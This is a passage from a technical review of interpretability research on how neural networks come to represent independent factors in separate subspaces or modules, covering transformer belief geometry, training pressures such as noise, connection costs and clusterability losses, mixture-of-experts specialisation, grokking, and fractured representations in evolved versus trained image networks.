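A network with no bias toward factoring could still pass through a factored stage if it learned the strongest patterns first. In the noisy data, each part's own pattern is much stronger than the correlations between parts. In the previous section's two-part example, where half the tokens were random, ignoring the correlation lost only about 0.003 bits. Any network that started with the most useful patterns would learn the separate beliefs early and the correlations late.

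This order of learning has good theoretical support in simple cases. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how a two-layer linear network with small initial weights learns the main patterns in its data one at a time. A pattern of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s to learn, so one half as strong takes twice as long. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a simplified attention model, whose heads become active one by one, each learning the most prominent feature that remains. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that nobody has proved that learning proceeds this way throughout training.

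Language models show a related tendency. Barez and colleagues summarise evidence that, early in training, these models mostly capture how often short sequences of tokens occur, and fit more complex structure later. *Position* (2026) suggests that the underlying bias may be towards patterns especially common in the data, which often happen to be simple.

Even without noise, the activations in Shai and colleagues' experiments first shrank to fewer than 10 dimensions and then expanded. This result fits the explanation particularly well, because a network that added patterns in order of strength would be expected to represent some parts before others.

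A network that comes close to a representation during training also may not be converging to it. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on a single Mess3 process for 10 million steps. The error in the beliefs they represented fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so it may approach a slightly different representation and pass near the exact one on the way. Networks trained on noisy data might pass through the factored representation in the same way.

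The need to produce an output could also favour factoring. A transformer converts its final activations into a score for each token with a linear map, and these scores correspond to log-probabilities. If the parts are independent and a token combines the outputs z₁ to z₅, then

log P(token) = log P₁(z₁) + log P₂(z₂) + … + log P₅(z₅).

The terms for a part with three possible outputs vary in at most two dimensions, and those for a part with four vary in at most three, so the scores for all 432 tokens need at most 12 dimensions. Even a network that tracked every combination in its middle layers might therefore reduce its representation to about 12 dimensions by the end, which is where Shai and colleagues mainly measured it. This explanation also predicts that noisy data will require more dimensions, because noise stops the log-probability from splitting into a sum. The factored embedding makes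 it less likely that the structure appears only at the output, but it doesn't show what the middle layers do.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the belief about each part corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities of that part's next output. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore look much like one that tracked the hidden states.

On other data, transformers do represent more than they need to predict the next token. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two Mess3 processes. The correct belief varies in five dimensions, but the next-token probabilities vary in only two. A linear map from the activations accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the belief, compared with about 45 per cent in an untrained network. But since only one process was active in any sequence, the experiment doesn't test whether transformers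 separate parts that are active together.

### How to distinguish the explanations

The most direct experiment would use data in which the correlation between parts is the strongest pattern. For example, two processes might each be almost unpredictable on their own, but their outputs might match for long stretches and then differ for long stretches. A network that learns strong patterns first should represent the matching early. A network with a built-in bias toward factoring should first represent each process separately, even though this barely helps prediction, and add the matching later. The experimenter would need to ensure that the matching couldn't itself count as an independent part, because if it could, both explanations would predict that the network learns it early.

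Changing the training method would provide a second test. *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes an idealised version of the optimiser Muon that, at least in two-layer linear networks, lacks the bias towards strong patterns and finishes learning the weaker ones first. If Muon removed the early factored stage from the noisy experiments, that stage would probably reflect the order in which standard training learns patterns. This evidence would be indirect, because Muon might also change other aspects of training.

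Researchers could also vary the size of the initial weights. The theory of learning patterns one at a time assumes small initial weights, and Ray and colleagues report that low-dimensional representations appear most cleanly under that condition. If a factored stage disappeared with larger initial weights, it would be hard to attribute that stage to the transformer architecture alone.

To distinguish beliefs about hidden states from output probabilities, the training data could combine processes that have more hidden states than outputs. Suppose each of five processes has five states but emits only 0 or 1. Representing the beliefs about each process separately would take 5 × 4 = 20 dimensions, while representing the next-output probabilities would take only five. If the middle layers contained five perpendicular four-dimensional subspaces, the need to produce the next token couldn't explain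 them.

These experiments matter because the explanations predict different results when parts of the data are strongly correlated given the text. Sentiment and genre were correlated in this way in the earlier example of the word "disturbing", which could praise a horror film or criticise a drama. A network biased toward factoring would tend to represent sentiment and genre separately and lose the connection between them, while one that learns strong patterns first might represent the connection as early as it represents either property.

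### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden processes behind ordinary English, so the correct beliefs for it can't be calculated. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, dealt with this by adding a hidden variable to text as Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, generated it. At every token, Jerpelea added one of eight directions to the model's activations, which slightly changed its word choice. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder and had no obvious connection with one another.

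The active direction depended on a process with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the process stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so each visit to a state lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

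An ideal observer that knew the ring and exactly how each direction changed the writer's word choices could identify the current state 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear map from the transformer's best layer identified it 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among eight states. The map accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs.

Much of that score doesn't depend on the ring. Jerpelea trained a control network on text with the same eight directions, except that the process could jump from any state to any other. On the original documents, this network accounted for 41 per cent of the variation and identified the state 52 per cent of the time. It could recognise the active direction from recent words without having learned which states follow which. The remaining 8 percentage points probably reflect what the main network had learned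 about the ring. The gap disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at text before the first change of state, where information about the ring doesn't help.

Jerpelea also tested whether the network arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. The average activations for the states formed a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because activations just after a change might still contain traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Those traces would pull the averages for neighbouring states together even if the network had learned nothing about the ring. When Jerpelea used only text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

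A more targeted search of the same text found a plane in which the states did form a ring. The plane accounted for 38 per cent of the variation between the states' averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring, the true order fitted best. In the control networks, the true order didn't stand out. This is good evidence that the network learned how the states follow one another, but Jerpelea didn't test whether changing the plane affects the network's predictions.

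The experiment studies belief states in a setting closer to natural language, but it doesn't test factoring because it had only one planted variable. Jerpelea proposes planting several, which would let researchers check whether a network gives each variable its own subspace when it also has to model everything else in the text.

### Searching an existing language model

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for beliefs that a language model had formed in ordinary training. The search relied on their shape. Beliefs about three states fill a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and points inside represent uncertainty. Beliefs about four states fill a tetrahedron.

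Levinson took 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and grouped those whose directions lay in the same low-dimensional subspace. Levinson then used a second network to test whether each group's combined activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. Thirteen groups passed, compared with only three when the features were grouped at random.

Several features that cover different kinds of text could together produce a triangle that doesn't represent a belief. Levinson therefore checked whether position within the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. One version of the test covered positions near the corners, and the other covered positions inside. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version, and two passed both. None of the three random groups passed either.

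Three random groups are too few to make this contrast convincing, though Levinson treats it as the central result. If passing had nothing to do with whether a group was random, all five passes would still fall among the 13 real groups about 29 per cent of the time. Two of the random groups, with 51 and 47 features, were also much larger than the real ones, which had at most 26. A larger group is compared with more single features, which could make the test harder to pass. The screening is better evidence that the method finds structure, because it started with as many random groups as real ones.

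Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards different corners and checked whether the text changed as expected. The most successful group seemed to track whether text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.419, not far above the best random group at 0.358. One of its three corners had no recognisable meaning, since a judge model identified the corresponding text only 6.9 per cent of the time. The group with the strongest predictive result had no clear interpretation. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

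Before searching Gemma, Levinson tried the method on a small transformer trained on data much like Shai and colleagues', generated by three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. The method found a group of features for each process without using labels. The groups accounted for 31 to 89 per cent of the variation in the corresponding beliefs, with an average of 61 per cent.

The results from this network appear to contradict the finding of perpendicular subspaces. Levinson plotted the activations along their principal components and concluded that the processes shared directions, because every plot that showed one process also separated the outputs of another. But principal components can mix perpendicular subspaces. If two processes cause equal amounts of variation along perpendicular directions a and b, the analysis may return (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 instead. Varying one process at a time,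 as Shai and colleagues did, would show whether the subspaces overlap.

### The proposed link to BERT's subnetworks

Shai and colleagues briefly suggest that factoring may explain the disentangled representations that Zhang and colleagues found in BERT. If BERT already kept sentiment and genre in separate subspaces, it might be easier for a mask to keep one and remove the other. The experiments don't test this conjecture, because they examined subspaces of activity rather than masks over weights.

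Separate subspaces don't guarantee that a suitable mask exists. In the earlier example of neurons that carry a + b and a − b, removing one direction isolates a. If the layer passes both signals on unchanged, a mask can't do this, because a mask can only keep or delete each signal. A mask can also appear to work without separate subspaces, since *Break It Down* found masks that favoured one property over another in networks with random weights.

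BERT also learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas the networks in these experiments predicted the next token. Sentiment and genre aren't conditionally independent given the text of a review, so at best BERT would resemble the noisy case, where networks eventually moved away from a factored representation if the noise was high enough. Zhang and colleagues' sentiment mask left most of the recoverable information about genre in place, which is hard to reconcile with the mask merely uncovering a clean split between sentiment and genre.

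Researchers could test this directly by training a transformer on the five-part data and saving copies throughout training. On each copy, they would learn masks that keep the belief about one part and discard the belief about another, then measure how much of the discarded belief a probe could still recover. If Shai and colleagues' conjecture is right, this leakage should fall as the subspaces become perpendicular. If the masks worked equally well on the untrained copy, factoring would not explain their success.

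## Training pressures that push functions apart

Shai and colleagues' transformers learned a separate subspace for each part of the data, although nothing in their training explicitly rewarded separation. Other networks develop separate modules only when researchers add a pressure to the training, such as noise or a penalty on activity. In some designs, researchers specify the modules in advance.

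What researchers can conclude from modular structure depends on how it arose. If it arises by default, they can look for it in existing models. If it arises only under a particular training pressure, they can expect it only in models trained with that pressure. If someone built it in, it shows that a network can work this way, but not that networks tend to learn to.

### When separate neurons use less energy

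Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues worked out when it is cheapest for each neuron to carry a single factor. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, studied a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in a layer of neurons and then reconstructs the input from them. The reconstruction must be perfect, and activations can't be negative. Among the networks that meet these conditions, the theory looks for the one that minimises

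average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where z is the vector of activations, and W_in and W_out are the weights into and out of the layer. The first term is the energy spent on activity, and the second is the cost of the weights.

Suppose the input consists of two factors, a and b, which range from −1 to 1. A layer with separate neurons could carry

a + 1 and b + 1,

where the added 1, the bias, keeps the activations from going negative. A mixed layer could carry

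(a + b)/√2 + c and (a − b)/√2 + c.

The weights cost the same in both layers, and a linear map can recover a and b from either one. The difference is the bias, c. If a and b can both be −1 at once, the first mixed neuron needs a bias of √2. If they never reach their extremes together, a smaller bias is enough. The table gives the average energy of activity for three datasets:

| Combinations (a, b) in the data | Independent? | Separate neurons | Mixed neurons |
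|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all equally common | Yes | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but a equals b 90% of the time | No | 4 | 6 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common | No | 3 | 2 |

In the first two datasets, encoding a and b in separate neurons incurs a lower penalty than mixing them, even though a and b are strongly correlated in the second. In the third, a and b are uncorrelated, but mixing them incurs the lower penalty because a is never at an extreme when b is.

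Dorrell and colleagues showed that factors don't need to be statistically independent to be represented by separate neurons, and that the range of combinations in which they occur matters more. Earlier work emphasized independence. In 2023, Whittington and colleagues proved that independent factors lead to separate neurons under the same constraints. That result still holds, because independent factors can occur in every combination.

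Their exact condition applies after subtracting each factor's mean and choosing its sign so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. Separate neurons are then optimal if and only if, for every set of weights w that mixes two or more factors,

(min w·s)² + Σ_(j≠k) w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ_j (w_j min s_j)².

Here s is the vector of factors, each minimum is taken over the dataset, and ⟨ ⟩ is an average. The first term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, the right-hand side is the total for separate neurons, and the middle term accounts for correlations. The condition doesn't depend on λ, and it always holds if each factor can take its lowest value while any other factor is at either of its extremes.

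Because extremes matter so much, removing a single data point can make mixed neurons optimal. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very rare combinations.

The theory explains why factors line up with neurons, which is a narrower question than whether they can be separated. Rotating the axes of the mixed layer recovers a and b even when mixing them gives a lower penalty. The theory also fits Driscoll and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks had specialised neurons when their activations couldn't be negative and training penalised activity.

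Ordinary training meets only some of these conditions. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that turns negative values into zero, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. But in the theory, only the penalty on activity favours separate neurons, and ordinary training usually does not include it, so the result does not describe what happens by default.

### Corners and missing factors

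Networks trained by gradient descent followed the same pattern. In one experiment, each image had a single bright pixel, and the network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it held there. With ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, each hidden neuron came to carry only one of the two answers. Without these constraints, the answers didn't separate across neurons. Removing combinations of region and position at the corners of the range made neurons mix the two answers, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. An autoencoder trained on realistic images was also more sensitive to missing corners than to correlations.

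Dorrell and colleagues also showed how an analysis can make a specialised neuron look mixed. They trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each neuron tracked one object. When the analysis included only two objects, neurons that tracked the third appeared to respond to both. A neuron that seems polysemantic may therefore encode a single factor that the researcher hasn't thought of.

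### Changing goals and connection costs

Researchers had found pressures towards modularity in simulated evolution long before this theory. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks whose goal changed every few generations. Each new goal combined the same subproblems differently. Modular networks emerged because they could adapt by changing how their parts were connected, whereas networks evolved for a fixed goal were usually not modular. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson obtained modular networks with a fixed goal by selecting for fewer connections as well as good performance.

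*Seeing is Believing* (2023) adapts connection costs to gradient descent. Its method assigns each neuron a position in space and penalizes every connection in proportion to its length. It also swaps neurons during training to shorten the connections further. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning.

Penalising connections doesn't seem to be enough to produce clear modules in networks trained this way. In an early version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman note that the researchers whose work they reviewed also needed another penalty or optimisation step, such as swapping neurons.

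### Noise that makes mixing expensive

Noise is another possible pressure, because a neuron that carries two signals can pass its errors on to both. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tested this with a task that consists of four unrelated functions:

y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), y₃ = f₃(x₃), y₄ = f₄(x₄).

A modular network would have four channels with no connections between them. The test network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and every neuron could connect to every neuron in the next layer. During training, each neuron received random noise with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h was the neuron's activation.

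The networks solved the task without separate channels when there was no noise or when its size was constant (α = 0), but they formed four channels when more active neurons were noisier (α = 1 or 2). Ordinary training therefore didn't produce modular wiring, even on a task made of separate functions.

This seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks with separate inputs and outputs for two sums used largely separate weights. But Csordás and colleagues used masks to find the weights that a function needed, whereas Qian and colleagues examined all the connections, including those whose effects cancel out. The four functions might also have been separable along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, which wouldn't be visible in the connections.

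The effect of α follows from how noise reaches the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the extra squared error is

ΔL = σ² Σ_i Σ_j W_ji² |h_i|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise, h_i is the activation of hidden neuron i, and W_ji is its weight to output j. When α is 0, the activations drop out and leave an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Rotating the hidden layer doesn't change this penalty, so mixing costs nothing extra. When α is 2, the penalty on each weight depends on how active its neuron is.

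Even that wasn't enough in a linear network without biases. The earlier example of a and b suggests why. In the first dataset, both layers would have an energy of 2 if they needed no bias. The biases that prevent negative activations raise this to 4 for separate neurons and 6 for mixed ones.

Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty that works without noise:

L_WA = Σ_layers Σ_i Σ_j W_ji² h_i².

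This also produced four channels. Penalising activity alone separated the functions too, but left some neurons permanently inactive. Penalising only the weights didn't separate them. The new penalty worked less well with tanh and sigmoid activation functions, which level off for large inputs.

With the penalty, the network also confined mixing to the layer where the task required it. When the task required combining two inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four channels afterwards. When the task instead required combining two of the results, it mixed them only in the last layer.

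Some common training methods may create a similar pressure. Dropout switches each neuron off with probability p, which is equivalent to adding noise with a mean square of ph², where h is the neuron's activation. Dropout with p at 5 per cent also led to modular wiring. Lange and colleagues had suggested that dropout makes networks look more clusterable by creating near-copies of neurons. In this task, where the functions are known, dropout appears to have separated them as well.

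The separation has costs. In small networks, stronger noise made the wiring more modular but increased the test error. The penalty also needed exponentially more data as the number of functions grew. Qian and colleagues estimate that the amount needed is roughly proportional to

D × m^D,

where D is the number of functions and m is the number of examples needed for one. If m were 10, four functions would need around 40,000 examples. A network that knew in advance that the functions were separate might need only about as many as for one function.

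Qian and colleagues report that networks with modular architectures generalised well beyond their training data. These networks had separate channels from the start, so the result supports building modules in but doesn't show that a network would discover them from a realistic amount of data.

### Forcing the weights into blocks

A more direct approach is to reward a network for keeping its strong connections within clusters. Filan and colleagues tried this in simple networks and reported little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, extended it to language models, using the measure

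C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

If connections ignored the clusters, k equal clusters would give a C of about 1/k. The training loss is the usual loss minus λC. These are the scores for Pythia-70M, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning with this loss:

| Clusters | Expected by chance | Before | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
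| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

The ordinary model was barely more clustered than chance, and so was an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Filan and colleagues likewise found that training makes networks only slightly more clusterable. The scores come from an approximate search, which must have missed better divisions because some scores fall slightly below chance.

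The new loss clearly changed the wiring. It also determined where the clusters were, because Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons into equal blocks before training. Training determined only what each block would do.

The 2025 study's findings conflict with earlier work by the same researchers. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that clusters learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the classes in CIFAR-10. The 2025 study also found some specialised clusters, including one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But blocks in an ordinary network were just as specialised, so training for modularity doesn't explain the specialisation.

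The circuits did become smaller. To find the circuit for each class, the researchers repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute to performance. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. The loss acted on only a small fraction of the network's weights, so removing those weights wouldn't fully explain the difference. Smaller circuits might be easier to study, even if the blocks have no clear purpose.

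A small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) could still solve the task with completely separate clusters, but Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry questions, performed worse with the clusterability loss. Gemma's clusters also didn't specialise by type of question.

The results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the paper's two interpretations of the same graph contradict each other. According to the main text, clustering made most examples solvable by only one or two of the four clusters, but according to an appendix, three clusters could often each solve an example alone. In a separate test, no single cluster in the modular GPT-2 could correctly handle about 80 per cent of the examples.

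### Modular wiring without specialised functions

Separate wiring may fail to separate functions because even a few connections can carry a lot of information. Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this with two recurrent modules of 25 neurons, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The correct answer was the first digit if one was odd and the other even, and the second digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other only a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

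They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. The modularity of the wiring was then

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p),

which ranges from 0 when the modules are fully connected to 0.5 when they have no connections. They measured specialisation by probing each module for both digits, removing one module at a time, and checking how strongly each module's activity depended on each digit.

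All three measures gave similar results. At a Q of 0.4, the modules had only about 11 per cent of the possible connections between them, or about 70 in each direction, but were still only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between modules remained, and accuracy fell as the researchers removed them.

Limited resources could make modules specialise even when each received both digits. The number of neurons mattered most in that design. Modules specialised when they became too small to recognise both digits alone. Forcing the output through a bottleneck of five neurons also increased specialisation.

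In Béna and Goodman's experiments, making the two digits match more often reduced specialisation. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, by contrast, correlation has little effect as long as all the extreme combinations still occur. But the theory finds the representation that uses the least energy, while Béna and Goodman limited the number of neurons and connections. When neurons are scarce and the digits usually match, recognising one digit may be a good enough way to guess the other. The theory's conclusion that range matters more than correlation may therefore not hold under every kind of pressure.

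Specialisation also changed while a network was processing an input. Well-connected modules became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. If the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling as the modules exchanged new information. A researcher could therefore classify the same module as specialised or general depending on when they measured it.

### Modules that compete for images

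Separating functions may require a training pressure on how a network uses its modules, as well as on how they connect. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of an image network into modules and, for each image, set the activations of all but the most active module to zero. They added a loss that favored a clear choice of module for each image and equal use of the modules overall. Without the part favoring equal use, one module could be selected for every image, leaving the rest untrained.

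With four modules in one layer, the competitive network correctly classified 57.8 per cent of images in ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes. An ordinary network scored 58.8 per cent, and one trained with Golechha and colleagues' clusterability loss scored 57.7 per cent. With 16 modules, the competitive network's accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent.

Knowing which module was most active gave much more information about an image's class in the competitive network than in the other two. The mutual information was 0.65 in the competitive network, 0.04 in the ordinary one and 0.05 in the clustered one, out of a possible 1.39. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, also went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

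This comparison favours the competitive network, because its training makes the most active module decisive. In an ordinary network, the most active block has no such role, and its identity could reveal little even if the blocks did different jobs. Ablation is a better test. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that was most often the most active for it, removed each module in turn, and measured the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

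| Network and layer | Fall on the module's own classes | Fall on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Clusterability loss, second layer | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Clusterability loss, third layer | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, the gap between a module's own classes and other classes was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it. The clusterability loss produced a larger gap than either, although most of the classes belonged to only a few of its modules. Competition had a clearer benefit in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 in the ordinary network.

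Rossigneux and Haroun describe the modules as emerging from training. The assignment of classes to modules did emerge, since the extra loss never used the class labels, but they chose the number of modules and allowed only one to operate at a time. When they kept the extra loss and left every module on during training, the most active module still depended on the class, but the modules didn't work well alone.

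Other methods also specify each part's function. Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, trained sparse networks to recognise chosen classes and to be uncertain about all others. Combining these networks often restored performance on the full set of classes. This is evidence that separately trained parts can work together, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network contains the same parts.

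### What experts specialise in

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are built-in parts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, tested whether experts specialize by subject, such as medicine or computer code, in two language models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B.

Researchers studied the experts in two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 topics. If an expert specialized in one narrow topic, all its features should fall under that topic. In the deepest layer tested in each model, an expert's 20 features covered an average of 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 if features were assigned to topics at random. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives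 and herbs and spices.

The experts therefore had some coherence, but most did not specialise in one narrow subject. A broad field such as medicine could include several of the 50 topics, so the test is weaker evidence against broad specialisation. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge other evidence that removing half of a model's experts can leave most of its coding ability intact, and that some experts respond more to particular languages. They point out that an expert can matter for Spanish without being used only for Spanish.

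Training may encourage each expert in a mixture-of-experts model to handle a mix of subjects. These models usually have a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use of the experts. If each batch contains only a few documents, the router has to spread tokens about the same subject across many experts. Unrelated subjects may also share an expert with little interference because they rarely appear together.

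*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) added a pressure in the opposite direction. The model selects a pool of experts for each document, without using subject labels, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Each layer has 127 experts for the router to choose from and one that is always on, and each token uses eight in total. The pool size varies randomly between documents so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

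To test whether groups of experts could work alone, the researchers kept those most relevant to a subject and deleted the rest:

| Experts kept | Fall in accuracy, ordinary model (points) | Fall in accuracy, EMO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 | about 1 |
| 12.5% | about 15 | about 3 |

Experts in EMO tended to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code, while those in the ordinary model responded more to things like prepositions and punctuation. With all experts available, EMO scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but slightly lower on the other four measures, by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

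Wang and colleagues also had to calculate the load-balancing loss over many documents, because balancing over only a few worked against the shared pools. This fits Lasy and colleagues' explanation. But the ordinary model seems to have been trained with the same balancing over many documents and still didn't work well with few experts, so small batches can't be the whole explanation. The document pools added a further pressure to specialise.

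*The Expert Strikes Back* distinguishes between the tokens the router sends to an expert and the words the expert's output promotes. An expert that receives tokens on many topics may still perform a single operation, because tokens about unrelated subjects might need the same one. Lasy and colleagues leave this possibility open, so their results rule out simple descriptions of many experts' inputs more clearly than they rule out simple functions.

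### A sparse subnetwork takes over

The experiments above mostly compare networks after training, but a network can also change which parts it relies on during training. This happens in grokking, where a network performs perfectly on its training examples long before it suddenly learns to handle new ones. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking in networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons.

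Each input was a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of three of them, and the network had to learn which three from 1,000 training examples. At first it got all the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100 per cent.

To find out which neurons were responsible, the researchers ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them, starting with the smallest weights, until the network's predictions changed. Before the jump, the network needed many neurons. After it, six were enough in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. The weights of the neurons that would form this sparse subnetwork were ordinary in size until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly. The weights of most other neurons shrank towards zero.

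The sizes suggest a possible algorithm. Three numbers that can each be 1 or −1 have 2³ = 8 combinations, so a network can assign one neuron to each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons. A network with four is possible, but training never produced one. Merrill and colleagues didn't examine the trained neurons closely enough to establish that the networks used either the six-neuron or the eight-neuron design.

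Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, which continues to shrink weights after the network has fitted its training data. Weight decay is more common in training than a clusterability loss or a limit on experts. It also acts differently here than in Qian and colleagues' experiments, where a penalty on weights didn't separate four functions. In grokking, the sparse and dense subnetworks are two solutions to the same problem, and the sparse one replaces the dense one, so the result doesn't show that weight decay would divide two useful functions between different neurons.

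In grokking, accuracy can jump much more abruptly than the underlying circuit grows. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Nanda and colleagues, which found that the generalising circuit grew gradually and that a rapid clean-up phase then suppressed the competing representations.

The same paper connects grokking with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains sparse subnetworks that could learn the task alone from suitable starting weights. In 2024, Davies and colleagues found that using a sparse subnetwork identified during the generalising phase greatly reduced the delay before generalisation. The network may therefore spend much of that delay finding the right subnetwork. However, lottery ticket experiments in 2020 had already shown that such subnetworks train more reliably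 after the full network has been trained briefly, so the starting weights alone may not determine which subnetwork will take over.

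## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

A network can learn to produce the right output without any of the added pressures in the previous section, but it may not be well organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this. It compares pairs of small networks that draw almost indistinguishable pictures. People had evolved one network of each pair on a website, and gradient descent had trained the other. The two networks in each pair produced their pictures in very different ways.

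### Neurons that can be seen whole

Each network takes a pixel's position (its coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre) and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces a picture that shows its output for every possible input. Recording a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel gives an equally complete image of that neuron's responses, which nobody could obtain for a neuron in a language model.

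The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors saw 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked, and the site produced the next 15 by randomly changing the networks that generated their picks. The networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Visitors could continue from each other's pictures and had no set target.

Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a network of the same shape random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. They needed the conversion because gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the skull network's original, sparser wiring. Since the two networks have the same shape, the trained one could have represented the evolved solution, so a lack of capacity can't explain why it learned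 a different one.

### What happens when one weight changes

In the evolved network for a skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape and others to its eyes, nose or mouth. The network has only 24 distinct neuron images, and the remaining neurons carry copies forward. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches and fine ripples, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output layer.

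Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning and almost always breaks its symmetry. The results for a butterfly were similar. In the evolved network for an apple, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side.

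A simple example shows how identical outputs can respond so differently. Both of these formulas compute |x|, the distance from the centre line:

w|x|, with w = 1

u · max(x, 0) + v · max(−x, 0), with u = v = 1.

Raising w to 1.5 changes the output from 2 to 3 at both x = 2 and x = −2, so the output stays symmetric. The second formula is symmetric only because u and v happen to be equal, so raising u to 1.5 breaks the symmetry by changing the output at x = 2 but not at x = −2.

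Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different places. The second formula is fractured, and so is the trained butterfly network, which encodes the left and right wings separately. A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In the trained apple network, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem, and one that changes the stem's colour also changes the background.

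A network can be fractured without being very entangled, like Csordás and colleagues' networks that learned addition twice in largely separate weights.

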